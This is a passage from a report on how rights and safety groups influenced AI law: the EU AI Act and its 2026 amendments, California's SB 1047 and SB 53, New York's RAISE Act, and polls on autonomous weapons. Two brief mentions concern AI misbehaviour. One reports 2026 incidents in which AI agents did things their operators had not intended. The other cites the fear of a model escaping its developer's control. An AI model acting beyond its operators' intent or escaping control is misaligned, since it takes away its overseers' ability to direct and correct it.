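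The EU's ban took effect in February 2025. The next month, Hungary's parliament passed a law under which the authorities could ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify people who attended. AlgorithmWatch's *Pride With Pride! Stop Mass Surveillance at Pride, Stop Face Recognition Now* treated the case as proof that the technology could "criminalize entire groups of people", and asked EU countries to pass national bans without exceptions. Attending a march is not one of the serious crimes for which the EU's ban allows exceptions. But the ban covers only live identification, so police who photograph a crowd and search a database later can argue that it does not apply.

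### Impact assessments and national security

The European Commission's AI bill put most duties on the companies that make AI systems and few on the organisations that use them. In November 2021, more than a hundred groups, led by EDRi, called for the law to require those organisations to assess how a high-risk system would affect people's rights before using it, and to publish the result. The bill contained nothing like this, but Parliament added it, and the final law includes it as the fundamental rights impact assessment.

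The assessment duty is the groups' best claim to have changed the text of the Act, because their demand was specific, came early and was missing from the original bill. The final duty is narrower than the demand. It applies to public bodies, companies that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health cover. It does not cover most private employers. Users must report the results to a regulator but do not have to publish the whole assessment.

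The groups ended up worse off on national security than when they started. The Commission's bill exempted only military systems. The Council added defence and national security, with France among the strongest advocates. The final law exempts any system used exclusively for those purposes, even if a private company runs it. Governments argued that the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. Campaigners replied that the EU's highest court had refused to let governments escape EU privacy law simply by invoking national security. They also said that an intelligence agency could now use systems that the Act bans the police from using.

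Much the same coalition made both demands to the same institutions at the same time, so organisation and access cannot explain why one succeeded and the other failed. An impact assessment requires some paperwork from a welfare office, whereas a limit on intelligence agencies would have taken away something governments valued. Governments were as unwilling to compromise on that limit as defence ministries have been on weapons.

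### The amendments of 2026

The Act's duties were due to take effect in stages until August 2027. The European AI & Society Fund's *Strategic actions for philanthropy and civil society*, a 2024 report for donors, warned that without active campaigners industry would use this period to "slacken rules and widen loopholes". In November 2025, before the Act's main duties had applied, the European Commission proposed to amend it through the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which it presented as a simplification. More than twenty groups had signed Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act*, an open letter asking the EU's institutions to protect the Act and its implementation. Parliament and the Council nevertheless agreed on the amendments on 7 May 2026, and they entered into force on 27 July.

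| Subject | Act of 2024 | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as policing, hiring and welfare | Duties from August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Industrial machinery | Under the Act's own high-risk rules | Under separate machinery law |
| Systems whose makers declare them not high-risk | Public entry with reasons and countries | Public entry without either |
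| Impact assessments | Required | Required, but users may reuse parts of a data protection assessment |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Employers must ensure a sufficient level | Employers must support its development |
| Sexual images of real people without consent, and child abuse images | No specific ban | Ban on systems that make them, from 2 December 2026 |

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow national authorities. The late standards were a real problem, since a company cannot easily comply with standards that nobody has written. As a side effect, the delay exempts any high-risk system already on the market before the new date, unless its maker changes the design significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, its maker and those authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

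The delay also affects the groups' main achievement, a legal requirement for impact assessments. That part of the Act now takes effect in December 2027, so welfare offices and police forces do not yet have to carry out the general assessment that campaigners first requested in 2021.

The amendments left the clause on live face recognition alone. They also left the national security exemption as it was.

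Campaigners had their clearest defensive success on registration. The Act lets the maker of a system in a high-risk field decide that the system is not high-risk, but the maker must record this decision in a public database. The Commission wanted to abolish this requirement. *AI Omnibus* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, says that civil society "has been successful in stopping" the change. The groups share the credit with the EU's data protection authorities, which advised against the deletion in January, and with Parliament and the Council, which both rejected it. The remaining public entry omits the summary of the company's reasons and the countries where it sells the system.

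The groups agreed that the amendments weakened the Act, but their accounts differ in emphasis. ECNL wrote that many of the worst changes had not prevailed. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine groups including ECNL, urged members of Parliament to vote the whole text down. It said that policymakers who care about rights should oppose such amendments outright instead of "presenting limited damage control as victories". It blamed industry and the German government for the exemption of machinery, and said that the Commission had relied on meetings with industry and had not used the advisory forum that the Act provides for. These accounts come from groups that lost, but the final text matches their description of what changed.

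Lawmakers added the new ban on sexual images to the Commission's proposal within months, after users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of such images around the start of 2026. EDRi and its allies agreed that the harm was real but thought the drafting was rushed. After a scandal with identifiable victims, the prohibition became law in about half a year, while about three years passed between the petition against face recognition and the partial ban of 2024. Keck and Sikkink's theory would predict much the same for bodily harm with a short chain of causes, and it also helped that no ministry wanted to use the product.

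### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. In May 2024 it adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which binds the states that ratify it. Countries outside Europe, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, joined the talks.

Rights groups had good access at first. From 2019 to 2021, ECNL took an active part in the committee that studied whether such a treaty was feasible. When governments began to negotiate the text, they moved the drafting into a group that observers could not attend. The news site Euractiv reported in January 2023 that the United States had asked for this because it did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to outsiders. Campaigners could still speak at the full sessions, but by then governments had often settled the wording.

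In the last months, the groups mainly demanded that companies have the same duties as public bodies and that there be no blanket exemption for national security. The United States preferred a convention that bound only public bodies, and several other governments sympathised.

The compromise on companies requires each state to "address" the risks that companies create, but lets it choose how. A state can apply the convention's principles to companies directly or declare that it will take other suitable measures. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it must still respect international human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence.

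The outcome on covering companies was slightly closer to what the rights groups wanted than the American position was, but the groups lost on security. They may not have caused even the gain on companies, since the EU also wanted companies covered and had far more influence in the negotiations.

The United States and Israel both signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature, in September 2024. A year later both voted against the UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Their signatures show that technology leaders with serious security concerns will accept binding rules on AI when those rules exempt their armies and intelligence services. Because of these exemptions, the convention is limited evidence about weapons policy, the issue on which those governments were least likely to change their position.

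### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol's failed attempt to impose martial law. The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Taiwan's legislature passed a similarly named act in December 2025. Both governments regard AI and the chips that run it as vital to their economies and security, and both laws give at least as much attention to promoting the industry as to restraining it.

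Korean groups such as People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and the digital rights group Jinbonet had opposed earlier drafts for years. In Taiwan, the critics included the Taiwan Association for Human Rights. Their demands resembled those of the European groups, which had by then published a lot of material that others could borrow.

| What groups asked for | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
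| A list of banned uses | None | None, though the government should avoid uses that cause harm and break existing law |
| Compulsory impact assessments | Companies should try to assess effects on rights | Government bodies must assess the risks of their own use |
| Rights for people whom a decision affects | An explanation, where that is technically and reasonably possible | The government is to arrange remedies and compensation for high-risk uses |
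| Serious penalties | Fines up to 30 million won, about $20,000, after a grace period of at least a year | None |

The Korean groups also tried and failed to remove the exemption for defence and national security. They had one earlier success. A 2023 draft would have written into law the principle that companies could release AI products first and face regulation afterwards. Rights groups and the country's National Human Rights Commission objected, and the final act does not contain the principle. The groups cannot claim sole credit, because the Commission is a state body with legal standing and made the same argument. But a researcher who read only the final act would miss their contribution.

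The threats from North Korea and China don't seem to explain these weak laws very well. Canada faces no such threat, and its AI bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended parliament. The EU passed a strict law and then postponed much of it because of worries about cost and competitiveness. Economic rivalry can weaken civilian rules in any democracy. Military threat probably matters more for the defence exemption, but most EU members wanted one too.

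Institutions may explain more of the difference in strictness. The European Parliament had long legislated on privacy and could rewrite the Commission's bill line by line, with help from specialised groups in Brussels. Korean and Taiwanese campaigners were fewer and had no comparable ally with power over the text.

### What studies of consultation show

Governments usually answer complaints about influence by pointing to their consultations. National AI strategies are a good place to examine these consultations, because many governments wrote one between 2017 and 2020 and most promised to listen to society. But a strategy is a plan for spending and policy with no legal force, so influence over one matters less than influence over a law.

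Jones (2022), in *Towards Civil Strategization of AI in Germany*, studied Germany's AI strategy of November 2018 and its December 2020 update. He counted participants, compared the documents with what civil society groups had published, and interviewed three representatives of such groups. Of the 91 contributors to the online consultation, fewer than a tenth were independent civil society organisations. The ministries then invited 142 people to six expert meetings, only one of whom was from such an organisation.

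More groups took part in 2020, when there were seven meetings with 110 participants. The ministries put most of these groups in one working group on labour and society and invited none to the meetings on health or industry. One participant said the agenda left little room for discussion. The ministries circulated the minutes but did not otherwise follow up.

The updated strategy mentions the common good and human-centred AI more often, but Jones found few specific measures or funds to support them. One interviewee said that civil society's concerns appeared "mainly in the headlines". Interviewees thought that the labour ministry, then under the Social Democrats, had involved civil society, which suggests that an ally in government mattered more than the consultation did. Officials wrote the final text in private, and Jones did not interview them. He acknowledges that this made it difficult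 to tell what effect the groups had.

The Czech government mapped the field, drafted its strategy, consulted on it and published it within three months, according to ECNL's *Being AIware* (2020). Academics wrote much of the section on law and ethics. One civil society organisation attended a public workshop, and human rights organisations had no role. ECNL's interviewees said that few such groups in the country had felt able to contribute, because they knew little about AI and did not yet see it as urgent. The government could have allowed more time, but few groups were trying to take part.

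ECNL says in *Being AI-ware* (2021) that it chose to study the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia because earlier research had singled them out for good practice in involving civil society. If rights groups had no part in one of these better cases, the typical national strategy probably involved them very little. ECNL campaigns for more participation, so it has an interest in finding shortcomings, but it also credits the Czech officials with speed and expertise.

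In the Netherlands, the economics ministry took the lead. TNO's *Comparison of AI Strategies in Finland, Sweden and The Netherlands* (2023) traces the official strategy of October 2019 to AINED, a 2018 paper by employers and researchers. Dutch rights groups had much more success in court. They sued the government over SyRI, a system that combined personal data from many agencies to flag possible welfare fraud, and a UN expert on poverty submitted a brief in their support. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI violated the right to private life. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) describes a major public and political debate that followed. The groups' influence is easy to trace in this case, because they brought the lawsuit and the government stopped using the system after the ruling.

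American agencies generally have to invite public comments before they make a binding rule, and must consider what they receive. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They kept 2,664 of the 13,698 comments after dropping attachments shorter than two pages and near-identical letters from mass campaigns. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked a sample by hand.

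Comments from civil society organisations cited 2.3 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and about eight times as many research articles. Businesses mostly cited websites. Self-citation was common among all types of organisation, but 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for more than half of it. These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence in their public comments, though companies can also present such evidence in private meetings and through lobbyists.

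Tran and colleagues measured what commenters supplied, not what agencies did with it. The earlier research they review is less encouraging for campaigners. One study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments in order to reject them, apparently to protect the rule in court. Other studies found that well-funded commenters, especially businesses, had more influence on final rules and mass letter campaigns had hardly any.

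Citing more research may therefore not help a group much while the agency is still writing its rule. It can help later in court, because American courts generally expect a challenger to show that someone raised the objection during the comment period, and an agency that failed to answer a serious objection may lose.

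## Campaigns for laws on the most capable AI models

The rights groups that lobbied over the EU's AI Act mostly objected to ways that police forces, employers and welfare offices were already using AI. A newer set of groups worries about disasters that have not happened, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. They want laws on the few companies that train the most capable systems, often called frontier models. Most of those companies are American, and the campaigners' clearest successes have come in California and New York.

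### Groups, donors and opponents

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, became known in May 2023 for a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. ControlAI is a London group whose home page, *Superintelligent AI*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Encode is harder to classify because it began with a typical rights cause and took up catastrophic risk later. Sneha Revanur founded it as a student in 2020 to oppose the use of algorithms in California's bail decisions.

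The safety groups depend on far fewer donors than rights groups, which are funded by their members and many foundations. The safety groups' largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another funder is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Critics often point out that Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic.

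Rights groups can go to court on behalf of people a system has harmed, as Dutch groups did over a welfare fraud system. Safety groups cannot sue over a catastrophe that has not occurred, so they rely more on scientists' warnings, draft legislation and private briefings for lawmakers. In 2026 they gained some actual incidents to cite. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by Britain's AI minister, describes several cases that summer in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, did things their operators had not intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute reported such incidents.

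The most persistent opponents are trade associations and technology investors, above all Andreessen Horowitz. They argue that state laws would slow American companies and help China. The companies that build frontier models have taken different sides on different bills.

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In California, an outside group can "sponsor" a bill by proposing it and helping the legislator who introduces it. SB 1047 had three sponsors in 2024: Encode, Economic Security Action California (a progressive group concerned about concentrated economic power), and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill, which applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train.

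Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024, partly at Anthropic's request. He dropped a new state agency for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges, and he limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress, while Elon Musk supported it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it targeted only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't take into account how risky a model's use was.

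Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group published a report favouring disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside verification. The next month Wiener expanded a modest new bill, SB 53, along those lines. Encode and Economic Security Action California, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, this time with the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

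| Subject | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Publish a framework and follow it |
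| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and more for repeat offences | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a report with each new model and send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of models.

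Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI did not publicly oppose it, but had urged Newsom to treat companies that complied with federal or European rules as complying with California's. Meta called the law a positive step. The companies had less to object to this time because the largest developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily.

Measured by preference attainment, the campaigners won disclosure requirements but lost nearly every provision that could have stopped a model's release. The requirements still have some value, because a developer that ignores its published framework now breaks California law. Google broke no law when it deleted its 2018 pledge on weapons. A developer can still rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

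The sponsors' influence on SB 53 is less clear. They kept the subject under discussion after the veto and helped with both bills, but the enacted version follows the advice of the governor's experts more closely than it follows SB 1047. However, Newsom would have had less reason to appoint those experts if he had not had to explain his veto of SB 1047.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. State assembly member Alex Bores, a former software engineer, and state senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the bill. Their version kept a ban similar to SB 1047's on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

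In December 2025, after heavy industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign New York's bill on the condition that the legislature bring its text closer to California's. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's, and gained a small oversight office. The duties take effect in January 2027.

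In both California and New York, the governor removed the part of the law that companies disliked most. California's compromise also limited how strict New York's law could be, since Governor Hochul could point to a law that the industry had already accepted.

### The fight over federal pre-emption

Opponents of state AI laws would rather have Congress override them all at once, which is called pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

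Safety groups had campaigned against the moratorium, but so had child-protection groups, musicians, 40 state attorneys general and many Republican governors. The states had many laws at stake. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of state AI laws grew from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024. It also reports that documents from 18 state AI committees dwelt more on AI's benefits than on its risks. Many state politicians who defended their right to regulate were therefore not especially alarmed about AI.

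In November 2025 Republicans tried again to pre-empt state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). When that failed, President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered burdensome, and agencies to look for funds they could withhold from states with such laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

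A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order works through lawsuits, money and intimidation. The privacy group EPIC has since contested every federal attempt at pre-emption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Rights groups and safety groups often compete for attention, but pre-emption threatened laws that each supported.

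Jay Obernolte, a Californian Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the most serious attempt at a compromise on 4 June 2026. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would freeze state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have to be audited twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The freeze would probably cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

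Safety campaigners therefore faced a real choice, because outside audits were one of the demands they had lost in California. But one safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it.

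In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it had little chance in a Republican Congress. The same month, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that Congress had no consensus on any approach and that Trump still opposed regulation.

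By early December 2026 Congress had enacted neither a law pre-empting state AI laws nor a frontier safety law. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think a federal standard is possible. Trump could still veto a standard he disliked.

### What the election money bought

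Both sides also spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections, mainly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on a campaign if they do not coordinate with the candidate. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
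| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Anthropic has also given millions to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that it does not spend the money on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Some of Leading the Future's funding sources are less visible. It passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

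The largest fight was over Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in the June Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan. Sledge, using federal records, counts $21.3 million spent for and against him. The figures in the table add up to slightly more, but either total is more than 40 percent of what the two networks spent on all the primaries. Bores lost, although his side spent nearly twice as much as the other. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future helped defeat an author of the law without electing an opponent of it.

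The networks were more cautious in the general election. Leading the Future's main spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost, as did most of the Republicans that either network backed. These results are weak evidence of what voters think of frontier safety, because Democrats did well generally and many of the adverts promoted candidates for their party loyalty. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns, including one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

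Voters had a more direct say on data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that day. People who object to a data centre near their homes may have no view on catastrophic risk, but politicians may find it easier to support a safety law if they see AI becoming unpopular.

### ControlAI in Britain

ControlAI built its support in the British Parliament mainly by briefing members one at a time. By December 2025, more than 100 MPs and members of the House of Lords had backed its statement, which called superintelligence a threat to national and global security. The statement asked the government to keep Labour's 2024 manifesto promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

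In September 2026 ControlAI sought support for a ban on superintelligence, a stronger demand than its earlier call for regulation, and fewer lawmakers signed. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter of 11 September from more than 70 MPs and peers, about one in twenty members of the two houses, including 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to support a ban and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The two lists of signatories should not be added together, because a member could sign both and someone who supports regulation may not support a ban.

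The letter concerned a bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced three days earlier. The bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Bills introduced this way rarely become law without the government's help, and the government said this one was not the right approach.

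The UK government has not introduced a frontier AI bill of its own. In a letter to a parliamentary committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that the government was struggling that month to agree on how far the rules should go.

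Ministers did take a smaller step on 19 October, when they tabled an amendment to a cyber security bill already before Parliament, with details to follow in secondary legislation (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). A week earlier, the Cabinet Office had said in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the bill might cover serious AI incidents, near misses and loss of control in essential services such as hospitals. In a critical article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that the amendment could let ministers inspect a developer anywhere in the world if, for example, an energy company used its model. That power could be significant, but it applies only when a model is used in services the bill protects, so the amendment is not a general law on frontier safety.

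The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted much more. Its November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), says that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and lists ten gaps. The missing measures include independent checks of safety claims, compulsory incident reports and powers to halt a model's deployment, much of which SB 1047 would have required or allowed in California. The committee also began an inquiry into a global convention on AI safety in 2027, under the G20 presidency. Such a convention would be close to ControlAI's other request.

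On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected an AI law. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports his argument that compulsory testing before release might reduce Britain's access to the best models. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. The committee concludes that Britain's dependence on the companies is a reason to legislate, because companies that cooperate voluntarily can stop whenever they like.

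There is some evidence for Reynolds's worry. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. But Britain had no frontier law at the time. The four-point gap between Britain and the EU is a better guide to what such a law might add, though a rough one, because Britain is a smaller market and companies might be more willing to leave it. Reynolds also said that rules were no use with no one to regulate, but Google DeepMind, which is American-owned, has its headquarters in London.

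ControlAI can fairly claim to have put a ban on superintelligence before Parliament. The government's cyber amendment and the committee's report are harder to credit to ControlAI, because both followed the summer's AI incidents, which would have worried ministers and MPs even without its campaign.

### How transnational the campaigns are

Ideas spread easily between countries in this field. American and British groups read the same research, make similar demands, and draw on international appeals for limits on superintelligence. Tallinn, an Estonian, funds work in several countries. But the people who got SB 53 passed were mostly Californians, who lobbied their own legislators and had a formal role under the sponsor system. Foreign allies had little to offer them, and no foreign government could have put useful pressure on Newsom.

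California also has most of the companies. They cannot easily withhold a model from their home state, so its legislature can regulate products that people use all over the world. Britain has a national parliament, a respected testing institute and many sympathetic MPs, but its ministers fear that regulation would keep the companies away. For Reynolds, access to American models plays much the same part as military advantage, M, did in the earlier inequality.

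British campaigners therefore depend more on action by other countries than Californian campaigners do. Reynolds's main objection is that no single country could pass such a law. An international agreement, which ControlAI's letter asked for, would answer that objection. But the US government would have to take part, and effective pressure on it is again likely to come from American voters, companies and state governments.

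### Whether the groups serve large AI companies

Critics accuse the safety groups of regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Some researchers on the left who study bias and surveillance argue instead that talk of extinction makes the companies' products sound enormously powerful and distracts lawmakers from people AI is already harming.

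The groups reply that their bills mostly exempt small companies and that large companies fought SB 1047. They also say that no company would pay for a campaign to ban its main project. The disputes have sometimes been bitter. In 2025 OpenAI, which was in litigation with Musk, subpoenaed Encode and other non-profits and asked whether he was funding them. Encode said he was not, and accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics.

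The bills are better evidence about regulatory capture than the donors' names. Capture explains SB 1047 poorly, because companies that wanted to burden their rivals would probably not have fought it as OpenAI, Google and Meta did. Capture more plausibly explains SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and which turned the leading companies' existing practice into law. But even that bill's $500 million revenue threshold spares small firms most of the compliance work.

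Public First is different because Anthropic is one of its main backers and the two want broadly similar rules. That does not make the rules bad, but the network's support is not independent evidence for them. Tallinn's position is harder to explain by self-interest. He still has money in Anthropic, and on the same programme as Reynolds he said that AI training should pause. A pause would stop the leading company from training the models its investors are paying for, even if, as a cynic could argue, it also protected that company's lead.

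## Opinion surveys and persuasion experiments

Campaigners on autonomous weapons and on frontier models both claim public support, and polls that ask simple questions mostly confirm it. But many people change their answer when the question mentions a rival's weapons or a lower error rate, both of which a defence ministry would be sure to raise.

### The Ipsos polls

Ipsos, a market research company, asked the same question about autonomous weapons in three surveys, and the coalition commissioned at least the last two. Ipsos told respondents that the UN was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention, then asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war.

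Opposition to fully autonomous weapons rose from 56 percent in January 2017 to 61 percent in late 2018. *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports the same figure two years later, from an Ipsos survey of 20,505 adults in 28 countries. About a fifth of respondents supported the weapons, and the rest had no opinion.

The 2018 survey covered 18,795 adults in 26 countries, and Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose...* (2019) gives results for each country. The table lists some of these results alongside the governments' later positions.

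| Country | Support use (%) | Oppose use (%) | Government's position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 50 | 37 | Calls a treaty premature |
| Israel | 41 | 41 | Opposes binding rules |
| Brazil | 36 | 46 | Proposed treaty negotiations |
| China | 32 | 60 | Supports a treaty on conditions |
| Mexico | 28 | 64 | Proposed treaty negotiations |
| United States | 24 | 52 | Opposes binding rules |
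| Britain | 21 | 54 | Resists binding rules |
| Russia | 18 | 59 | Opposes binding rules |
| Belgium | 17 | 63 | Proposed treaty negotiations |
| South Korea | 15 | 74 | Prefers voluntary measures |
| Türkiye | 12 | 78 | Abstained in the UN votes of 2023 to 2025 |

Public opinion is a poor guide to these positions. Brazilians were more favourable to the weapons than people in most countries, yet their government proposed negotiations. Opposition was highest in Türkiye, whose government has never voted for the UN resolution. Opinion and policy match better in India and Israel, where public support for the weapons was highest and both governments resist a treaty.

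Military threat does not explain public opinion very well either. South Koreans, who live within range of North Korean artillery, were almost twice as likely as Israelis to oppose the weapons.

Some of the samples are weak. Ipsos polls online, and it warns that its respondents in China, India, Russia and Türkiye were richer, better educated or more urban than the general population. It surveyed only about 500 people each in India, Israel, Russia, South Korea and Türkiye, so differences of a few points between those countries could be due to chance. Russian and Chinese respondents may also have been careful about what they told pollsters.

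People answer differently when asked about a treaty than when asked about the weapons. In 2018, 68 percent of Dutch respondents told Ipsos they opposed using autonomous weapons. A year later YouGov, also polling for the coalition, asked people in ten European countries whether their government should support a ban. Eighty percent of Dutch respondents said yes, as Swissinfo's *Poll* reports. Across the ten countries, almost three in four did, according to Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019). The coalition quoted the result to diplomats in Geneva the same week.

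### Polls since 2025

The best recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). It surveyed 1,000 people each in Britain, China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan and the United States in January 2026. On a seven-point scale, respondents rated six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

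The fully autonomous system came last in all nine countries, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, and only slightly (3.89). In 2018, Ipsos surveyed seven of these countries and found majorities against autonomous weapons in all of them. People may have grown more tolerant since Russia invaded Ukraine, or they may object less to a defensive system than to a weapon for use "in war". The surveys' questions differ too much to tell which explanation is right.

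Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions. People who objected on principle gave the fully autonomous system lower ratings, but their objection was almost unrelated to their views of the six uses taken together. This is awkward for the coalition, which expanded its campaign in 2025 to cover software that proposes targets for people to approve, because the public does not seem to apply its moral objection to such software.

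The best predictor of support for military AI was believing that AI benefits society in general. People who favoured using military force were also more supportive, as were people who distrusted Russia in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain. Only about 5 percent of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was among people within the same country.

Polls on frontier AI show large majorities for regulation. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 percent of Americans wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI that January, 87 percent of British adults backed a law making developers prove their systems safe before release, and 60 percent would outlaw AI smarter than humans. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn, 64 percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or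 not until it was proven safe and controllable.

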